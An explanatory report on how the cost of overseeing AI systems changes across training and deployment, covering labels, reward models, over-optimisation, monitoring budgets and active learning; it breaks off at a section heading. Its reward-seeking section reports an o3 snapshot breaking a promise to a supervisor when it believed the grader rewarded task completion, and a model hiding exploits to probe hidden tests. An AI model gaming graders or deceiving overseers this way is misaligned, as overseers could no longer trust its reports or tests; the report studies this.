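# How the cost of overseeing an AI system changes over its training and deployment

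## What oversight costs and how to count it

Oversight of an AI system is everything people do, directly or through tools, to judge the system's behaviour and step in when needed. People label a model's outputs during training, test the model before release, monitor it in use, and repair it when they find a fault. This work takes money and working hours, in amounts that change over the system's life. A system should need less watching once it has learned its job, but people also give more capable systems more work and harder work, which someone has to check. Whether oversight gets cheaper or more expensive over time depends partly on the system and partly on what the total cost is divided by, such as the number of tasks.

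### What people pay for at each stage

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from text, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Oversight is a small part of the cost and consists mostly of choosing the data. Workers filter out harmful content and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

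Further training on feedback needs less computing and far more labour than earlier training. Much of the money goes on preference labels, which record a person's choice between two model outputs and are used as training data. To get more use from the labels, developers use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people would prefer. In active learning, the learning algorithm chooses which examples a person labels. A query is one request by a learning system for a human judgement or for help. In learning theory, a mentor is a supervisor whom the system can ask what to do.

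Prices for labels vary widely. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30, and one that AI models write and judge costs 1 to 2 cents. The human figure covers only labour and comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Simpler judgements cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost about 8 cents when people did it and about a tenth of a cent when a language model did, based on a total of $28 for nearly 26,000 comments.

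Testing before release comes next, although developers often alternate between training and testing. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-engineering tasks, at several hundred dollars, and a development cycle can include dozens of passes. Human graders can cost more than the computing. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) estimates $1,080 for a round of 108 test conversations if two people at $20 an hour spend 15 minutes on each. With AI models playing the users and doing the grading, the round cost 17 cents, but this compares only prices, not whether the two kinds of grader would catch the same faults. Spending on tests is also less useful if the model recognizes that it may be undergoing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become more common.

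Deployment is the stage at which the system does real work, increasingly as an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Tests cannot cover everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that testing long sequences of actions costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage, so some of the checking has to happen while the agent is running. Some of that checking is done by a monitor, an automated check that reads a system's outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks wrong. Escalation means passing a flagged case to a stronger monitor or to a person. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and each one that reaches a person takes up paid time. An intervention is a person stopping, redirecting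 or taking over from a running system.

The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time. They handed over small tasks, at most glanced at the run, and reviewed the result at the end.

When a review finds a fault, somebody has to pay for a correction, which means changing the system or undoing what it did. Eventually a successor replaces the system, and some of the earlier costs recur. Rerunning an automatic test suite can cost very little. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, estimates $35 to $57 for each frontier model. New human labels and grading cost more. The stages are also less separate than this sequence suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard lifecycle stages for compatibility with existing rules, but warns that agents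 blur the boundaries because tests before deployment predict their behaviour in use so poorly.

### A formula for the bill

All these payments fit into one line:

C = F + N(q·h + c) + k·r

- C is the total cost of oversight over some period, in money or in working time.
- F is the fixed cost of labels and tests.
- N is the number of actions the system takes.
- q is the share of those actions that a person reviews.
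- h is the cost of one review.
- c is the cost of automated monitoring per action.
- k is the number of faults people find, and r is the cost of correcting one.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) proposes testing agents with reusable checks that experts write once. It uses a formula similar to this one to calculate when writing the checks lowers the total cost. If people review everything, the cost is N·h. If experts first spend F on checks, and people then review only a share q, the cost is F + N(q·h + c). The checks lower the total cost once N exceeds F / (h − q·h − c), provided the denominator is positive.

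At the chat-agent prices above, two reviewers spending 15 minutes each make h equal to $10 per conversation, and the automatic check makes c about 0.16 cents. If the checks cost $5,000 to write and people still review a tenth of the conversations, the checks break even after about 556 conversations, a little over five rounds of 108. If a successor arrives after three rounds and needs a new set of checks, the first set will have cost more than it saved.

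The terms also affect one another. The quickest way to lower C is to lower q, but the formula leaves out the damage from faults that nobody finds, so an operator who reviews nothing has a very low C. Comparing the oversight costs of two systems therefore means little unless the systems reach the same reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a comparison, from an evaluation called READY. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, so the first needed about a third more review.

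Raising q adds to the reviewers' wages and can also make their reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard that escalates five actions a day to its reviewer with one that escalates five hundred. The busier guard can be less safe, because routine cases use up the attention the reviewer needs for the one dangerous case. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment on reviewers, but it is a good reason not to treat h as a constant that buys the same quality of review at any volume.

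### One agent at two points in its life

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, and a person spends one minute reviewing each one. Later, the agent performs 40,000 actions a day. People now trust it with most of them and review only 5%, but the work is more complicated, so each review takes three minutes.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day (N) | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Share reviewed (q) | 100% | 5% |
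| Minutes per review (h) | 1 | 3 |
| Human minutes per action (q·h) | 1 | 0.15 |
| Human minutes per day (N·q·h) | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Human time per action has fallen by 85%, but the daily total has risen sixfold, from about 17 hours to 100, which takes a dozen or so reviewers instead of two. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can mislead readers about how the burden of overseeing the agent has changed. To keep the total at its old level with three-minute reviews, people could look at only 333 of the 40,000 actions, less than 1%.

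The table covers only human time, which is most of the cost here. At $20 an hour, human time on the later day costs $2,000. Automatically checking every action at the chat-agent price would add about $63, though a monitor that had to read long agent logs would cost more.

Neither row of results says what the oversight costs per unit of useful work, and for that one has to know what the actions achieved. Say that in the early period a finished task took 20 actions. The agent completed 50 tasks a day, and each took 20 minutes of human review. If tasks still take 20 actions later on, the agent completes 2,000 a day and review falls to 3 minutes per task. But suppose that the agent now spends 200 actions on each task. Then it completes 200 a day, and each one takes 30 minutes of review, half as much again as at the start, even though review per action has collapsed. (A 200-action task may well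 be worth more than a 20-action one, in which case a better unit would be the hours of human work that the agent replaces.)

A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the cost of oversight per unit of useful work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can cost enough to undermine the main reason for having an agent, which is that it works by itself. The manager who has to find the reviewers needs to know the total cost of oversight.

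### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect learning to reduce the cost of supervision. A system that has learned what its overseers want should make fewer faults, so k falls. It should also ask less often and give people less reason to check, so q falls. The fixed cost F spreads over a growing number of actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this expectation. It models a person and an agent as two players who each decide when oversight is worth its cost, and proves that minimal oversight is compatible with safety guarantees under particular conditions on the structure of the game. A given real system may or may not meet those conditions.

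The opposite expectation, that capability raises the cost of supervision, mainly concerns h and N, because harder work takes longer to judge and a more useful system is given more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The correction cost r may also rise, because a system with wider powers can do things that are harder to undo, and c may rise if only a stronger monitor can follow what the system is doing. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do, but not of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

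*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) turns this into an economic model. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is w·t/S, where t is the time until the outcome is known, S is the verifier's stock of experience and w is the verifier's wage, which itself depends on experience. t is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. Experts need less time but charge more, so a verifier with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per check. This cost is broader than h because it includes the period in which someone is liable for an error that has not yet surfaced. The model shows how verification could become the bottleneck, but it does not measure how fast that is happening. Some of what goes into h can also be improved without changing the reviewer. For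 example, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cut the time people spent finding an agent's errors by redesigning the display of its steps.

Both expectations can be right, because q can fall while h rises, as in the example. Total review time falls only if q·h falls faster than N grows. In the example, q·h fell by a factor of almost seven while N grew by a factor of forty, so total review time rose.

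A falling q is also ambiguous. People may review less because they have good evidence that the system needs less review, or because they have stopped paying attention to a system that is nearly always right. In the accounts, this loss of attention looks like a saving. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that better AI can weaken the economic incentives for oversight, and that organisations which ignore the real cost of vigilance either overpay for supervision or "quietly lose it".

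### The problem as stated in 2016

Researchers discuss most of this under the name scalable oversight, which now covers methods that let a weaker or slower overseer judge a stronger system, usually with help from AI. The term was more about budgets when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. The paper considered a designer who knows how to judge the system's work properly but lacks the resources to do it often.

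Their example was an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend a few hours inspecting every training run. The designer therefore uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on those may learn to hide the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while still counting its performance on all of them. The robot would have to learn which of the easier signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. In the version they found most interesting, the robot requests the judgements that would teach it most. They suggested starting with simple control tasks and showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts, to see whether the robot would learn nearly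 as fast as when it sees every reward. In the formula, this is an attempt to lower q to 0.1 during training without slowing learning much.

Later writers considered how difficult AI behaviour is to judge, as well as how much judging it costs. A 2022 definition of scalable oversight by Bowman and colleagues, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents alongside the original, concerns systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated as problems. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, and no known literature on applying human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

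*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on cost. Its central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person would understand after enough study, but studying every action that closely would be too expensive. Developers then have to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem they can catch. The essay also suggests that labels may not keep getting cheaper, because if larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each one.

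## How a reward model stretches human judgements

A training run can need feedback on millions of outputs, and at $1.30 a label, each million would cost $1.3 million. Developers instead buy tens of thousands of labels, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores as feedback on everything else. This turns a cost that would have grown with every output into a fixed cost, part of F in the formula for the total bill. The cost doesn't stay fixed for long, because training keeps changing the system whose outputs the reward model scores.

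### From labels to scores

Each preference label usually compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these labels. The reward model is normally a language model whose final layer produces a single number, the score. Developers then train the original model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

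Fitting scores to choices requires a rule that connects the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. With a gap of 3 points it would be 95%. Only the gap matters, much as with chess ratings, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

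During fitting, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all the labels.

After that, the reward model can score outputs that nobody has looked at, and the only extra cost is computing. Fifty thousand labels at $1.30 cost $65,000. Spread over ten million scored outputs, that is 0.65 cents each, and over a hundred million it is less than a tenth of a cent. The ratio can be far more extreme. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested reward models that had learned from as few as 600 comparisons on more than a million answers. (The ones with 600 comparisons did worst, as one would expect.)

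### The 2017 demonstration

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this could work on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had tried. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair.

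On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each. The agents improved a lot on most games but never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 labels and less than an hour of their time.

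Christiano and colleagues trained agents using a reward model, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. They estimated that the reward model reduced the need for human feedback by a factor of about 1,000. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about five hours, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

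The researchers asked for labels less often as training went on, so that after twice as many steps, people answered about half as many queries per step. At that rate, the total number of labels grows slowly, with each doubling of the length of training adding roughly the same number.

They also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning, which worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The early clips had come from an agent that could barely play, and a reward model fitted to them captured only part of what makes play good, so people had to keep labelling as the agent changed.

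### Why good scores stop meaning good outputs

Even if a reward model's errors are pure noise, its scores will overstate how much training has achieved. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours both good answers and ones the reward model happens to overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked this out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for the case where the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the true quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise, so half of the gain is real when the two variances are equal.

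Noise of this kind would slow progress but not reverse it. In the experiments, however, true quality rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. This problem, called over-optimisation, arises because a reward model can be systematically wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from, and training pushes the system towards those outputs if they score well.

Measuring the effect with people would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

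They measured how far optimisation had moved the system with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and the original system give to the same outputs. Writing d for its square root and R for the gain in gold score, they found two curves:

- Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

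Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast over-optimisation reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and its data. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

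More labels raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many fresh labels raised it substantially, so more computing could not replace more judgements.

Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the system directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods as well.

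### What additional labels buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, both proved in a simplified model and tested in experiments. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use up. If K is well below log M, some of what the labels could teach goes unused. If K is well above it, training has gone further than the labels support and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer who wants to train harder against a reward model therefore needs more labels, and the number rises exponentially with K.

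The experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. At $1.30 per comparison, the price of human labels, the largest set would have cost $390,000. Under the fitted curve, a second improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or $1.6 billion. This estimate shouldn't be taken too literally, because it extrapolates to 4,000 times the largest set. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost equally well and gives 150 million comparisons, or $195 million, which is still more than anyone would pay for that improvement.

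In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of adding prompts for training against a fixed reward model levelled off. With over 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then barely moved. Adding data to the reward model itself did help. On mathematics problems, where the labels marked solutions as right or wrong, the reward model kept getting better at picking out good solutions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. These results don't support the claim that more preference data hardly helps, for which the paper is sometimes cited, including by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped when the share of newly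 collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues also found that the same reward model improved a larger system less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% for a system with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. A reward model that was worth its cost for one generation of systems may be worth much less for the next.

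Collecting labels during training looks cheaper than collecting a larger set beforehand. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model after every 64 choices, using answers from the current version of the system and choosing the pairs on which the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the results of 200,000 labels collected in advance. They expect a million labels collected this way to match a billion collected in advance, but this is a projection from curves that stop at a fraction of those numbers. Their findings do not contradict the square-root law, which applies when all the comparisons are chosen beforehand. The method requires labellers to be available throughout the run, as they were for Pong.

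### When the system learns what the grader rewards

A system can over-optimise even if it has no notion of being scored. A more capable system may also learn what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever automated process scores the system's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a system reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking system behaves identically to one that does what its developers want.

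Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how strongly a model seeks reward by changing what it believed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of AI-written documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour and users or company leaders who want the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the roles. Both copies then did the same task, and the more their behaviour differed in the direction the grader was said to reward, the more reward-seeking the model was. As a check, the researchers ran the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model meant to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

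They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some of the beliefs concerned matters as trivial as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while the results for conflicts between users, leaders and the law changed much less. The growth was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others.

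In the most striking test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

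The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Early in training, an error in the grader mostly does damage on outputs that happen to run into it. But a reward-seeking system can act on the error wherever it expects the same grading, including on tasks that nobody labelled. Developers therefore need a more accurate grader as they train harder against it, and a cheap label can end up costing more than it saves. Correcting the system also gets more expensive. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking system may do well on alignment tests for the wrong reason, and that further training may only teach it what graders reward in more situations. The size of this extra cost is unknown,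 because their measurements cover coding tasks and fairly artificial dilemmas, and nobody has yet estimated the cost of a grader error.

### The price of one judgement

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks whether the result is correct. The available kinds of judgement differ enormously in price.

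| Kind of judgement | Rough price each | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's judgement | $100 | 15 minutes at $400 an hour |
| Crowdworker's preference label | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues, labour only |
| AI-written preference label | 1 to 2 cents | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Run of a unit test | a quarter of a cent | 10 seconds on the 2017 machine of Christiano and colleagues |

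The hourly rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which reports what recruiters advertise for attorneys. The 15-minute figure is an assumption, and a hard legal question could take much longer. The unit-test figure assumes a rented machine at $700 a month, or about a dollar an hour, and leaves out the cost of writing the test.

At these prices, one expert judgement costs as much as 77 crowdworker labels or at least 5,000 AI-written ones. But the price of a human label depends mainly on what the person has to judge. The Atari labels of 2017 cost about 0.7 cents each, less than an AI-written label costs now, because anyone could compare two short clips in a few seconds. A quarter of an hour of a lawyer's time costs about 14,000 times as much.

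Gao, Aouad, Asghari and their colleagues all take their labels from a large reward model and treat them as the truth. Their experiments show how much worse a small reward model does than the large one, but they cannot measure the risk that the large model's labels are worse than people's. These set-ups still depend on human judgement. Asghari and colleagues built their simulated labeller on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it had learned from real human feedback. Human labels were therefore stretched twice, first to train the labeller and then, through its labels, to train the smaller reward model.

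When answers can be checked, software can also generate finer labels. Hou and colleagues labelled each step of a mathematical solution by having a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. A reward model trained on these step labels beat one trained only on final-answer labels, but the advantage did not carry over reliably to science questions or programming. Someone would have to set up the labelling again for each kind of task.

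Automatic checks spread a fixed cost over many uses, as a reward model does. If an expert spends an hour at $400 writing a test and the test runs 100,000 times, the expert's time adds 0.4 cents to each run. But AI systems can also exploit tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. Developers who rely on tests have to pay people to look for such exploits and repair the tests afterwards.

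### What laboratories spend on human data

Spending on human judgement is rising quickly, so better use of labels is not making it cheaper overall. The feature *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it spent by about five companies. It also describes a move towards smaller datasets that experts make to order, at premium prices.

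Revenue at individual suppliers also rose in 2026. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The Information reported separately that Mercor's competitor Handshake, which hires lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade answers, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

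About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. For the first half of 2026, that would be roughly $410 million. Even if every contractor had earned a lawyer's $400 an hour, this would have paid for about a million hours of work, and more at lower rates, compared with the five hours of work an Atari game took in 2017.

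More expensive experts and new kinds of work for them have therefore more than offset any saving from smaller datasets, so the total bill has risen. We cannot tell from these revenue figures how much of the rise is due to price and how much to volume, because they do not include the number of labels and they also cover evaluations and other services. They also do not give the cost per unit of useful work, which may well have fallen. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells that knowledge, but his company's sales so far are consistent with it.

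Mercor is also preparing for customers who want fewer labels. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where a model can practise tasks without a person judging each attempt. Some researchers expect such environments to replace some human feedback. Laboratories would then pay experts to build the exercises and their checks rather than to grade answers.

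## Choosing which judgements to ask for

If a reward model already predicts with near certainty which of two answers people will prefer, paying someone to confirm the prediction changes the model almost not at all. Active learning tries to avoid this expense by letting the learning algorithm choose which examples people label. In theory the savings can be enormous, but experiments with language models have found anything from large savings to none, depending on how the algorithm chooses examples and what the labels are for.

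### Finding a threshold on a line

Suppose a program scores every message between 0 and 1 for how threatening it looks, and a company wants to find the threshold at which its moderators start removing messages. Assume that the scores are evenly spread and that the moderators are perfectly consistent, removing every message at or above the threshold and keeping the rest. The error ε is the share of messages that the company's estimate of the threshold puts on the wrong side.

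If moderators label n messages at random, the scores of neighbouring labelled messages are about 1/n apart. The threshold lies somewhere between the highest-scoring message they kept and the lowest-scoring one they removed, but moderators can't tell from the labels where in that gap it is. They therefore need about 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε.

Bisection needs far fewer labels. The first query is a message with a score of 0.5. If the moderators remove it, the threshold is at 0.5 or below, so the next query is at 0.25, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range, so about log₂(1/ε) labels are enough.

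| Error (ε) | Labels at random | Labels by bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 14 |

Learning theorists call the number of labels needed to reach a given error the label complexity. Here the saving is exponential, because each extra digit of accuracy requires ten times as many random labels but only three or four more chosen ones. At $1.30 a label, the random labels in the last row cost $13,000 and the chosen ones about $18.

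### Where the saving disappears

Now suppose the moderators remove only a particular scam, which always scores between 0.412 and 0.413. Bisection can't start, because knowing that they keep a message scoring 0.5 doesn't show whether the scam scores higher or lower. The algorithm must first find an example, which takes about 1,000 random labels. Two bisections then find both ends of the band to within 0.0001 with about 26 more labels. Rare faults in an AI system pose much the same problem. Most of the money goes on finding the first example, so anybody who already has one, perhaps from a user's complaint, can avoid that expense.

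Flexible model classes also make it harder to rule out messages that don't need labels. After a few labels, the thresholds that are still possible disagree only about messages in one small gap, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. A more flexible class may contain, for almost any message, a classifier that fits every label so far and gets only that message wrong. Theorists measure this with the disagreement coefficient, which is small when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of examples. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves that the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically if the coefficient is bounded and the labels contain no noise.

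Real labels contain noise, and one wrong label can make a bisection discard the half that contains the threshold. The algorithm can collect several labels for each message, but most of the messages it selects are close to the threshold, where moderators are most likely to disagree. If 51% of moderators would remove a message, establishing that this is a majority takes roughly 10,000 votes. In general, detecting a majority when the split differs from 50% by ε takes about 1/ε² labels. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) cites a proof that no active learner can avoid needing this many labels in the worst case, and labelling randomly chosen messages does as well up to a constant factor.

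The same paper recovers the exponential saving in labels, again for a bounded disagreement coefficient, by letting the classifier abstain for a penalty slightly smaller than the expected loss from a random guess. The algorithm then no longer has to determine which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. In a deployed system, though, someone has to handle the cases on which the classifier abstains, so the extra review work may offset part of the saving in labels.

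### Near-ties in preference labels

Preference labels are noisy even when labellers are careful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into a choice probability, a gap of 0.1 means people pick the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Zhao and Jun (2026) work out how many labels a learner needs under these conditions in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*.

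They assume a fixed pool of answer pairs and a reward that is a linear function of d features. The labels collected so far give each pair an estimated score gap with a confidence interval around it, and the aim is to learn which answer people prefer in every pair. Many earlier methods ask about the pair with the widest interval. Zhao and Jun object that a wide interval lying entirely above zero has already settled which answer is better. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

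D − |m|

where m is the estimated gap and D is half the width of the interval. This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

The paper's example has d unrelated pairs of answers, each with its own feature. The gap between the two answers is 1 in every pair except one, where it is ε. A method that chooses pairs only by width keeps returning to all of them until it has settled the hardest, which takes about d/ε² labels. The new algorithm drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hardest pair still needs about 1/ε² labels, because selection doesn't reduce the noise in each label. Half of the 200 labels therefore go to two answers that people like almost equally, where a mistake would matter least.

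A more elaborate algorithm comes with a guarantee for any such pool. The main term in its label complexity is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V_λ(z) / g(z)²

Here λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair, g(z) is the true gap for pair z, and V_λ(z)/t is roughly the variance of the estimated gap after t labels. The formula describes the best way to divide the labels when the hardest pair determines the total. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any reliable method. ρ* is at most 2.8 times that bound if no true gap exceeds 3 points, and at most 19 times if none exceeds 5. To get this guarantee, the algorithm must end by asking people all the queries from its main phase again, because the statistical argument requires queries chosen without regard to earlier answers.

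On real comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, the simpler algorithm produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection. It also did better when the reward models picked the best of eight answers, although some of those differences were within statistical error. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which suits the theory. In a normal training run, the rest of the reward model also changes, and the system keeps producing new pairs of answers to compare.

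An agent that learns by acting must also produce the behaviour before people can compare it. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that their basic algorithm's average shortfall in reward falls roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A second version gathers candidate comparisons in batches and selects the most informative. It reached comparable performance with far fewer queries, and several people could answer the queries in a batch at the same time.

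### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

A reward model built on a large language model has no simple confidence interval. A common substitute is an ensemble of many small output networks, called heads, which sit on top of the same large model and each produce a score. Asghari and colleagues used 100 such heads in addition to the main one. Each combines a fixed random network with a second network trained on the labels. The random networks make the heads' scores differ on unfamiliar answers, while training brings the scores closer together where there are labels. The extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

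For every prompt, the system writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that people will prefer one answer in a pair to the other, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. The variance is zero if all the heads predict 95%, and also if they all predict 50%, meaning that people would be evenly split. If half predict 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help to show which half is wrong. The rule therefore does not keep requesting labels for a pair already known to be nearly tied, whereas Zhao and Jun's algorithm would continue until it had identified the preferred answer.

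One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The Google DeepMind experiment

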